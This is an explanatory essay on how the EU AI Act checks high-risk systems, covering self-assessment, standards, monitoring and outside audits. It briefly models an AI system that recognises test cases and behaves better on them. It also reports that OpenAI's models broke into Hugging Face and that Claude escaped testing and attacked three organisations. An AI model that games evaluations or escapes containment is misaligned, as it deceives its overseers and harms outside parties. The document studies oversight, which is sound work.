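Some providers must use a notified body instead, under Annex VII. The notified body assesses both the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can obtain the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's tests. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the quality management system.

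The conformity assessment route depends on what the system is for. The dates in the table come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published in July 2026 to amend the Act.

| Kind of high-risk system | Route under the Act's 2024 text | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, education, credit scoring, policing, migration and other listed uses | Internal control | 2 December 2027 |
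| Stand-alone biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider's choice of internal control or a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | The procedure in that product's own law, which often involves a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

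When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery. According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission will instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery rules by August 2028.

The Commission can extend the notified body route to hiring programs and the other stand-alone systems without a new law. It must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Nobody can yet judge how well internal control works, since no provider has to use it before December 2027. Even then, vendors' declarations will be poor evidence, because a vendor that has overlooked a fault will still declare conformity. The Commission will need findings from market surveillance or outside research instead.

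### How standards make a duty checkable

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" training data. An engineer can't test for either until somebody turns the words into a procedure. For a ranking program, a standard might name the groups to compare, the statistic to calculate, the smallest acceptable sample and the way to report uncertainty. Two laboratories that followed the standard should get similar results from the same program.

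Harmonised standards do this for EU product law. They are technically voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider that follows one meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider that chooses another method has to justify it. *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* (Berendt, Danos and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers for the view that the extra cost and difficulty usually lead companies to follow the standards.

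Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards through their joint committee, JTC 21. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests the standards, sends officials to the meetings as observers, and reviews the finished texts. The presumption of conformity begins only when the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard's reference.

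The Commission's reviewers use a checklist that addresses vague duties. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that a provider can show compliance in a way others can verify, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the competence of the company that makes it.

JTC 21 has struggled to deliver the standards on time. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, then missed the August extension that the Commission granted when it updated its request in June 2025. A dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

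The Commission also considered whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall aim differ from the Act's. Such management standards usually treat risk as whatever might keep an organisation from its objectives, while the Act addresses risks to other people. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a vendor no presumption of conformity.

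The Commission announced the first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). All the others were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's research service.

EN 18286 will help the vendor's quality manager with the first of her three checks, because it gives detailed criteria for the company's procedures and a presumption of conformity if the company meets them. But she can't use a quality management standard to judge whether the program's scores for women are acceptable. EN 18286 helps to establish that the company followed a proper process, while the standards that could establish a measured property of the program are still missing.

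The delay was one reason for the 2026 amendments. The high-risk rules would otherwise have applied from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products. The Commission had proposed making the new start dates depend on when the standards were ready, but Paul, Weiss report that the legislators chose fixed dates instead. The vendor of the ranking program may therefore have to assess the program in late 2027 with little more than a standard for its own procedures.

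The Commission could fill the gap itself, since the Act allows it to issue "common specifications" with the same legal effect as harmonised standards. In February 2026 it was not planning to, but said it might publish guidance instead and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### Are the criteria too vague to verify?

Mökander and colleagues raised the problem of vagueness when the Act was still a draft. They called the draft a good starting point and disagreed with critics who thought it would stifle innovation or leave large technology companies untouched. They wanted changes or clarification on seven points, and emphasized two most, that legislators should translate vague concepts into verifiable criteria and that they should strengthen the safeguards around internal checks.

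In the earlier example of 500 applicants, the program failed the four-fifths rule, but the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Whether the program passes therefore depends on which test the vendor chooses, and the Act does not specify one. The Act requires the vendor to set metrics and thresholds in advance, which prevents it from choosing the more favorable test after seeing the results, but a vendor that expects a poor result can still choose that test beforehand.

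Defenders of the Act reply that its wording is deliberately broad. One law has to cover exam marking, credit scoring and border control, and a threshold that suits one would be absurd for another. Standards are also easier to revise than legislation when the technology changes. These are good reasons to leave numerical thresholds out of the law, but only if someone else sets them, and nobody has done so yet.

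They could add that outside auditors would have to interpret the same vague terms. Auditors who checked platforms under the Digital Services Act disagreed about what "reasonable certainty" of a user's age required, and being outsiders did not help them agree. The point seems right, so anyone who wants to replace internal control with audits still needs better criteria. But the platforms' audit reports are public, so researchers could compare and criticise the auditors' interpretations. A hiring vendor's choice of fairness test may appear only in technical documentation that outsiders never see.

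The Act is also inconsistent about missing standards. A provider of biometric systems that has no harmonised standard or common specification to follow must go to a notified body instead of using internal control. The vendor of a hiring program assesses its own product whether or not such standards exist. If vague criteria make self-assessment too unreliable for face recognition, it is hard to see why they don't do the same for hiring. The legislators' explanation was the shortage of experienced assessors, which may justify a temporary exception but does not make the vendor's own judgement more reliable.

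### Can a company check itself?

Berendt and colleagues argue that self-certification contradicts basic principles of independent oversight, particularly in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement. They want the Commission to use its power to extend outside assessment so that third parties audit every high-risk system before and after release. They concede that such audits cannot guarantee safety. Two of the paper's nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a German testing company that might gain business from compulsory audits, though this does not make their argument wrong.

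Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite a welfare fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes, and hiring software from the US company Workday, and say that internal checks neither detected nor disclosed the harm in either case. They also misstate the Workday ruling when they write that the software was "conditionally certified to have had a disparate impact". The court had conditionally certified a claim of age discrimination, which lets applicants pursue it together, but had not decided whether the software discriminated. Neither system had gone through a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The Rotterdam case shows that an organisation can miss or keep quiet about a serious fault when no such procedure binds it, but not how often a company would do so if it had to sign a declaration and risked a fine.

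The fine's deterrent effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the vendor discovers a bias shortly before release, and fixing it would cost €600,000 in work and lost sales. A vendor that cared only about money would fix it if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, came to more than €600,000. With a fine of €15 million, any chance above 4% is enough. But for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the *lower* of €15 million and 3% of turnover. If the vendor's turnover is €40 million, the maximum is €1.2 million, and the chance has to exceed 50%. The 2026 amendments extended this treatment to somewhat larger companies.

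This calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and decency, all of which make an honest declaration more likely. It also assumes the maximum fine, which an authority might not impose. But under internal control no outsider examines the program before sale, so the chance of detection depends almost entirely on what happens afterwards. The argument from responsibility therefore holds only if there is active market surveillance, which a conformity assessment can't provide.

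Fines do even less about honest mistakes. If it never occurs to the vendor's engineers that career gaps might lower mothers' scores, they won't test for it, and the quality manager will sign in good faith. The maker's superior knowledge doesn't help here, because the people who check the program share the assumptions of those who built it. An outsider might share them too, but has a chance of bringing different ones.

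A company can reduce the problem without hiring anyone by giving the assessment to staff who did not build the program, letting them report directly to the board, and having them repeat a random selection of tests. These measures would fit Mökander and colleagues' call for stronger institutional safeguards and keep the advantage of inside knowledge, but Annex VI does not require them.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

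Better standards would largely answer the charge of vagueness, but they raise another difficulty. Setting the minimum acceptable impact ratio at 0.80, for example, is a decision about discrimination. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) points out that the EU's product safety system was meant to keep political decisions with the EU institutions and leave "purely technical" ones to standards bodies. That division more or less works for a plug or a lift cable. But according to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE mark to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

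The Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted 143 participants in JTC 21, a committee that writes these standards. More than half came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The group also objected that the committee published neither its minutes nor a list of its members. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) maintained that transparency was a key principle for the standards organisations, and that the minutes went only to participants for reasons of data protection and copyright. The campaigners complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho.

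The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broad discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

The Commission's reply in February 2026 is probably the fullest defence of the system. The Commission argued that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies naturally take part because they are the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that bind the Commission's own expert groups, AI providers could not take part. The Commission also said that any interested party can comment on a draft during a public enquiry, and that it helps fund groups representing consumers, trade unions, environmental causes and small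 businesses. The small-business group leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' count. The two may have classified independent consultants differently, or different people may have answered. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy, because the results are on a closed platform, and the committee's member list there gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The Commission also said it had no official statistics.

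Critics and defenders also emphasise different facts about democratic control. Berendt and colleagues write that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a harmonised standard, while the Commission points out that both can raise a formal objection. After an objection, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's reference. Elected politicians can therefore force a review of a fairness threshold they dislike, but they can't remove it without amending the law.

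The critics propose several remedies. Berendt and colleagues want public money and stronger procedural roles for academics and civil society in standard-setting. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the Commission issue common specifications on questions of rights, and that a benchmarking institute address any issues JTC 21 avoids or answers inadequately. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, proposes in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that legislators write requirements precisely enough to leave the standards bodies little room for interpretation. This proposal addresses the objection most directly, but it would also give up some of the flexibility that defenders of broad legal wording value.

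The committee has already made its choices about a standard by the time the Official Journal publishes its reference. The Commission argues that the standard becomes part of EU law only then, so the public has no special claim to see earlier drafts and minutes. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards but had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

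The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. This counts in the system's favour because it contradicts the charge that the Commission simply approves whatever a private committee sends it.

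She was less satisfied with the secrecy. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and had suggested ways to do so. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it could act on them through its proposed regulation to replace the current EU rules on standardisation, which Adach (2026) welcomed in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. If the new rules required JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its members' employers, a rejected applicant's lawyer could at least find out who had argued for the threshold that the ranking program passed.

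## The view that monitoring in use matters most

A conformity assessment can apply a standard's threshold only to tests done before the system is sold. People who favor monitoring regard such an assessment as a forecast, possibly a good one. They want regulators to put most of their effort into checking how the system performs once it handles real cases.

### Why a test before sale goes out of date

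The ranking program's results can get worse in the months after its declaration of conformity, even if nobody changes the code. Employers may start using it for jobs that the vendor never tested. Applicants may work out what it rewards and rewrite their CVs. Recruiters who checked every score in the first month may read only the top ten names by the sixth.

The vendor will change the program too, if only by retraining it on new hiring decisions. In the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* page, the EU's legislators call monitoring "key" to dealing promptly with risks from systems that, like this one, keep learning after release.

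Some harms are also too rare for a test to catch reliably. Suppose a fault makes the program misread one application in 10,000. A test of 3,000 CVs would miss the fault about 74% of the time. At 200,000 applications a year, the fault would affect about 20 people, one of whom might complain.

Finally, a test can mislead if the system detects it and behaves differently. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) models a system with a true failure rate of 6% facing a test meant to enforce a limit of 5%. The system passes a 400-case test 74% of the time if it recognises every test case and fails 60% less often on those cases, but only 0.2% of the time if the auditor secretly draws the 400 cases from real use. These figures come from a model, not from observing any product.

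### The monitoring plan

The AI Act's current text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires providers to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically", so the vendor cannot simply wait for complaints. Where relevant, the vendor must also analyse how the program interacts with other AI systems, such as a chatbot that interviews applicants and passes on its summaries. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

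The vendor must write a monitoring plan before release, because the plan is part of the technical documentation. A useful plan for the ranking program would state which data employers will send, who will recheck a sample of the rankings, and what error rate will trigger action. Article 72 does not specify any of these details.

The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took away its power to do so. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools apply. The legislators wanted providers to be able to tailor monitoring to their own organisations. This flexibility is sensible for a small vendor, but an authority will struggle to compare ranking programs if every vendor chooses its own measures.

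Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. The maker of a face recognition system may therefore learn very little about how well it works for the police.

### Reporting serious incidents

Some events are too serious to leave to the vendor's own analysis. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the provider these deadlines for telling the market surveillance authority:

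| What has happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement (roughly, unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states) or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it has established that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later.

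The provider then investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so their makers have to use this channel only for breaches of fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system. This fits an AI system whose failure wrecks a city's water supply better than it fits the ranking program. A woman ranked 240th gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. Nobody becomes aware of a serious incident until somebody compares the rankings of many women and men, so the duty to report discrimination depends on good monitoring.

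### What the authorities can do

CMS, a law firm, notes that market surveillance authorities can investigate and obtain a system's training, validation and testing data. Under *Article 74*, they can also obtain its source code, but only if the code is necessary to assess whether the system conforms and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

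The 2026 amendments gave some of this work to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI. It now supervises most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order the company to give access to its system and preserve data. The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors. The vendor will normally deal with a national authority instead if it built its ranking program on another company's model.

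### How long a rise in errors stays hidden

Whether monitoring works depends largely on how quickly it can detect a change. Suppose the vendor asks employers to pick one application in ten at random and have an experienced recruiter read it without seeing the program's score. If the recruiter and the program disagree about whether to invite the applicant, the vendor counts an error. The error rate was 5% at release and has risen to 8% a year later.

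The vendor wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of rechecked applications it needs is then

[(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 380.

The 0.03 is the rise to be detected. Setting the alarm 1.645 standard errors above the old rate limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 adds enough cases for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Among 380 cases, the vendor would expect 19 errors at the old rate and about 30 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at around 26.

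Since employers recheck only one application in ten, the program has to rank about 3,800 applicants before monitoring can detect the rise in errors. By then it will have made about 114 more errors than at the old rate. A vendor that pools 200,000 applications a year from all its customers can reach 3,800 in a week. An employer monitoring alone, with 2,000 applications a year, would need almost two years. If errors rise only for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, even the vendor needs about 76,000 applications, which takes four and a half months.

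These figures are optimistic because they assume that the vendor knows the old rate exactly and tests only once. If the vendor has to compare equally large samples from before and after the change, it needs about 830 rechecked applications in each. If it repeats the test on new data every week, it will get two or three false alarms a year from a program that has not changed.

Some statistical methods allow continuous checking without accumulating false alarms, but they take longer to detect small changes. deVadoss simulated such a monitor on 2,000 streams of cases in which the failure rate started at 2%. When the rate jumped to 20%, the monitor raised the alarm in every stream, after 55 cases on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor caught the change within the next 1,000 cases in only 45% of the streams. Monitoring can therefore catch a collapse in performance quickly, but it is much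 less reliable against a modest decline, which could still affect thousands of applicants.

The random sample matters as well, because a vendor that looked only at how well new employees perform would learn nothing about the good applicants whom the program ranked too low to be hired.

### When an updated program is a new program

The calculation also assumes that all 380 cases come from the same version of the program. If the vendor retrains it every night, employers will recheck only about 55 applications per version.

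This problem matters in law because a substantial modification makes a system legally new, while a change assessed in advance does not. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) quotes the recital that gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a program that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. A respiratory disease starts to affect older patients disproportionately, so the provider retrains the program overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a new way of explaining decisions, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy remains stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, because the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families.

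Both sides have a case, because the program still does the same job about as accurately, but it now makes different trade-offs between patients that nobody assessed in advance. Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only if it keeps its function, its commitments on matters such as fairness and accuracy, and how well it meets them overall. The new constraints and explanations change the commitments, so the triage program would normally count as new. This test is clearer than the Act's, but performance never stays exactly constant, so somebody still has to decide how large a drop matters.

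Small updates are especially hard to check because their effects can add up undetected. If ten updates each raise the ranking program's error rate by 0.3 percentage points, the rate goes from 5% to 8%, but detecting any one of those increases would take about 33,000 rechecked applications. A vendor that compares each version only with the previous one could honestly report ten statistically insignificant changes. The vendor should compare every version with the one it originally assessed.

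Ferrario also asks when two copies running at the same time count as the same system. The provider in the example has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If one finds a fault, the others need to know whether it affects their copies too, but the Act contains no test for stand-alone systems. The answer to Ferrario's question also determines whether the vendor of the ranking program can pool data from employers who have each customised it.

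Whether a system counts as the same one also matters for older programs. Under the 2026 amendments, the high-risk rules will not cover a type of system that was on the market before the rules start to apply, unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A vendor that released its ranking program in 2026 and left the design alone would therefore have no duty to monitor it under Article 72. This exemption is hard to defend on this view, because the program's users and their applicants will keep changing.

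### A rate with an expiry date

Suppose one vendor reports 10 serious incidents in a year and another reports 40. If the first vendor's program handled 20,000 applications and the second's handled 400,000, the first vendor reported one incident per 2,000 applications and the second one per 10,000. The vendor with fewer reports therefore has a reported incident rate five times higher. Its count may also be low because it looked less carefully for incidents. Article 73 does not require vendors to include the number of decisions in the report, so the authority would have to ask for it.

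A fall in incidents can also mislead, because people may have stopped using the system. deVadoss gives an example in which a system's failure rate has risen to 20% and the fallback, such as having people do the work, fails 1% of the time. Switching to the fallback prevents 19 failures in every 100 cases, but if the extra work costs more than those failures would have, the switch does more harm than good even though incidents fall. Regulators therefore need to know how often the fallback was used and what it cost.

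In October 2026, deVadoss proposed replacing the one-off verdict of a conformity assessment with a claim about a failure rate. The claim would include the exact version of the system, the mix of cases it will handle, a maximum failure rate, a level of confidence, and the number of cases after which the claim expires. For the ranking program, the claim might be that version 4.2, used for office and warehouse jobs in stated proportions, has a failure rate below 5%, with 97.5% confidence, and it might expire after 50,000 applications. Supporting this claim would require no more than 11 failures in 400 audited cases. The claim would lapse early if monitoring raised an alarm or the vendor changed anything, and recruiters would go back to reading the applications themselves.

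deVadoss objects that the AI Act's assessments do not say how confident anyone is in the result or how long it holds. This is not quite fair to the Act, because certificates from notified bodies are valid for no more than four or five years, depending on the kind of system. It is right about confidence, though, and about the ranking program, whose vendor declares conformity under internal control with no expiry date.

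The proposal settles the identity problem by treating every change as a new system. This rule is clear, but it requires a lot of new data. At 55 rechecked applications a day, the vendor would need a week to collect 400, so it could never support a claim about a program that changed nightly. Repeated testing also creates more chances to approve an unacceptable version. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 recertifications in which some versions had a failure rate exactly at the permitted limit, which made them unacceptable. Ordinary retesting approved at least one of these versions in 23% of the sequences. Halving the permitted risk of error at each round cut that to 1%, but then only 21% of the good versions passed.

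An overall failure rate can also hide a much higher rate in a small group. If the failure rate is 15% for 1% of applicants and 2% for everyone else, the system passes a 400-case audit 85% of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, an audit would need 31,200 cases to support a separate claim about that 1%.

All of the paper's numerical evidence is synthetic, and nobody has tried the scheme on a real product. Its most useful idea is for vendors to add a sample size, a confidence level and a review date to their declarations, so that employers learn much more from them. This probably does not depend on the rest of the proposal, and a vendor could do it now.

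### General-purpose models

Monitoring matters even more for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers cannot list all the uses in advance. The Act gives the Commission powers to investigate these models instead of putting them through a conformity assessment, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can first ask a developer for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate EU-wide risks. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

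Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access can include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the source code, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the tests and prepare for them. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

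These powers were soon tested. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was looking into both companies. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

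The Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, according to Bloomberg's sources, though a spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the replies. The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

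The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers dispute how far the rules reach. Stanciuc describes an opposing argument, that the companies may have failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The incidents partly support the view that monitoring matters most, because they caused harm that no assessment before sale had prevented. But monitoring that began only at release would have missed them too, so monitoring of the most capable models has to start while the developer is still testing.

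### Who gathers the evidence?

The main objection to relying on monitoring is that the provider both collects and interprets the data. The vendor of the ranking program chooses which applications to recheck, what counts as an error, and whether a link to some harm is "reasonably likely". In the example above, 30 errors among 380 cases would trigger the alarm, but not if the vendor reclassified 8 of them as matters of judgement, leaving 22.

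The problem is larger for frontier developers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and others complain that the most demanding duties in this area depend on the companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify the companies' claims about, for example, their computing power and test results.

Defenders can reply that somebody has to watch the system every day, and only the provider and its customers can do that. The provider also writes its monitoring plan before it sees the results, so an authority can check whether it later changed the definition of an error. Employers hold their own records and can contradict the provider. deVadoss goes further, proposing that an independent party draw the sample and judge the outcomes, because a company that controls those judgements can corrupt the whole scheme. That would largely meet the objection,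 but it would also turn part of the monitoring into an independent audit.

These safeguards work better against a vendor that hides a known fault than against one that avoids finding faults. The reporting deadlines start only when someone becomes aware of an incident, and a vendor that rechecks one application in a thousand will become aware of very few. An authority can demand the records, but they will show no errors if nobody reread the rejected applications. In its 2027 guidance, the Commission could reduce the incentive not to look by recommending a minimum share of decisions to verify, although the template will be voluntary. Whether makers report what they do find is a separate question, and medical devices offer the longest record on it.

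## The view that outsiders must audit

Internal control and post-market monitoring both leave the provider to examine its own system and interpret what it finds. Supporters of outside audits think that someone the provider does not control should examine any system that could do serious harm. They rarely want to abolish the other checks. Brundage and colleagues, who make a detailed case for auditing frontier developers, describe audits as a complement to internal safety work and regulation.

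### Reasons not to look, and not to tell

Suppose an engineer at the company that sells the ranking program proposes testing it for bias against applicants over fifty. If the test finds bias, the company has to fix it, delay the next release or sell a program it knows is biased, and the test report may become evidence in a lawsuit. If nobody runs the test, the company avoids all of this. Even an honest manager may prefer that the engineer work on a feature customers have asked for.

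A company that looks for problems in its own systems may still ignore what it finds or keep it quiet. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams in AI companies to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside auditor might not have changed their minds, but the executives would have had to overrule a written finding that they could not order the auditor to rewrite.

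A defender of self-checking can reply that the companies themselves disclosed such incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four by the end of September and that Meta had also come forward (Mascellino, 2026). This is evidence that companies with a lot to lose sometimes report on themselves. However, an organisation whose systems a model has entered may notice and go public first, which gives the model's developer a reason to disclose. A rejected applicant usually can't do this, so the vendor of a ranking program has less reason to speak up.

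### Questions that insiders don't ask

According to research that Brundage and colleagues cite, even a company that wants to find its faults can miss them through groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. They also cite tests in which two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed them. An auditor who works with several developers can also recognise a fault at one company after seeing it at another.

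The people a system affects know things that neither engineers nor auditors do. A blind applicant may have discovered, for example, that her screen reader's software saves a CV in a layout that ranking programs can't read. An audit that compares results for male and female names wouldn't reveal that. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, draws on a survey of 152 people in and around algorithmic auditing. It recommends that audits directly involve the people a system is most likely to harm, and that companies tell people when an algorithm helps to decide about them. The 2024 proposal *Addressing the regulatory gap* would involve outsiders through EU law, by giving researchers and civil society groups access to data and models, at least for high-risk systems.

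An outside auditor does not necessarily have this knowledge. An accounting firm may know no more about screen readers than the vendor does. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, supports outside assessment if legislators design it well. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public.

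### What a pass is worth to an outsider

An employer who reads that a program has passed a check also has to decide how far to trust the result. Suppose 100 vendors each sell a ranking program, and 80 of the programs are sound while 20 have a serious bias. Each vendor checks its own program. All 80 sound programs pass, but so do 14 of the biased ones, because their vendors asked the wrong questions or explained away the answers. An employer who buys a program that passed then has a 14 in 94 chance, or about 15%, of getting a biased one, which is not much better than the 20% chance from picking any of the 100 at random.

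Now suppose outside auditors examine the same programs. They wrongly fail 4 of the sound ones but pass only 4 of the biased ones. The employer's chance of getting a biased program falls to 4 in 80, or 5%.

These figures are invented, but the argument for outsiders depends on the one that changed the most, the share of faulty systems that pass. An outsider who knows too little about hiring software, or who sees only what the vendor has prepared, may also pass 14 of the 20, and the employer then gains nothing from the audit being independent.

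An outside audit is also useful when the vendor is honest. The employer can't tell a strict self-check from a lax one, so a careful vendor gets little credit. Brundage and colleagues expect the same problem among frontier developers, where careful companies pay for safety work while careless ones can make similar claims for less. A credible audit lets customers tell careful companies from careless ones.

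### Hired auditors and uninvited investigators

"Outsider" covers two kinds of auditors who work very differently. Companies hire the first kind under contracts that let them read internal records and interview staff, but the company usually has a say in what they examine and what they may publish. Brundage and colleagues found that most contracts between AI developers and their evaluators were individually negotiated and confidential, and that some developers did not disclose who their evaluators were.

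Other investigators work without being invited. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' facial analysis programs this way, and the researchers with the automated TikTok accounts studied advertising to minors. Both groups chose their own questions and published what they found, but they could use only what anyone could see from outside. A company can make even that difficult. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' browsers.

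A hired auditor is better placed to find out whether a company follows its own policy or has a risky unreleased model, but an uninvited investigator can more easily raise embarrassing questions. Supporters of outside audits therefore have good reason to want both. Brundage and colleagues write mainly about hired auditors, but they also want legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues compared outside audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable. The institutions that decide who may audit, what access they get and what happens afterwards matter as much as the audits themselves.

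US legislators spent much of 2026 building such institutions, mostly for hired auditors.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Illinois was the first US state to make frontier developers hire an outside auditor. The state senate passed the bill, SB 315, by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July.

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the Illinois law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in one incident. Examples are expert help with a biological weapon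 and a model that escapes its developer's control. The law does not cover bias in a ranking program.

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework that explains how it manages such risks, and hire an independent third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and assesses its internal controls for complying. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

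Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. Employees who reveal violations get protection against retaliation, which may also make them more candid when an auditor interviews them.

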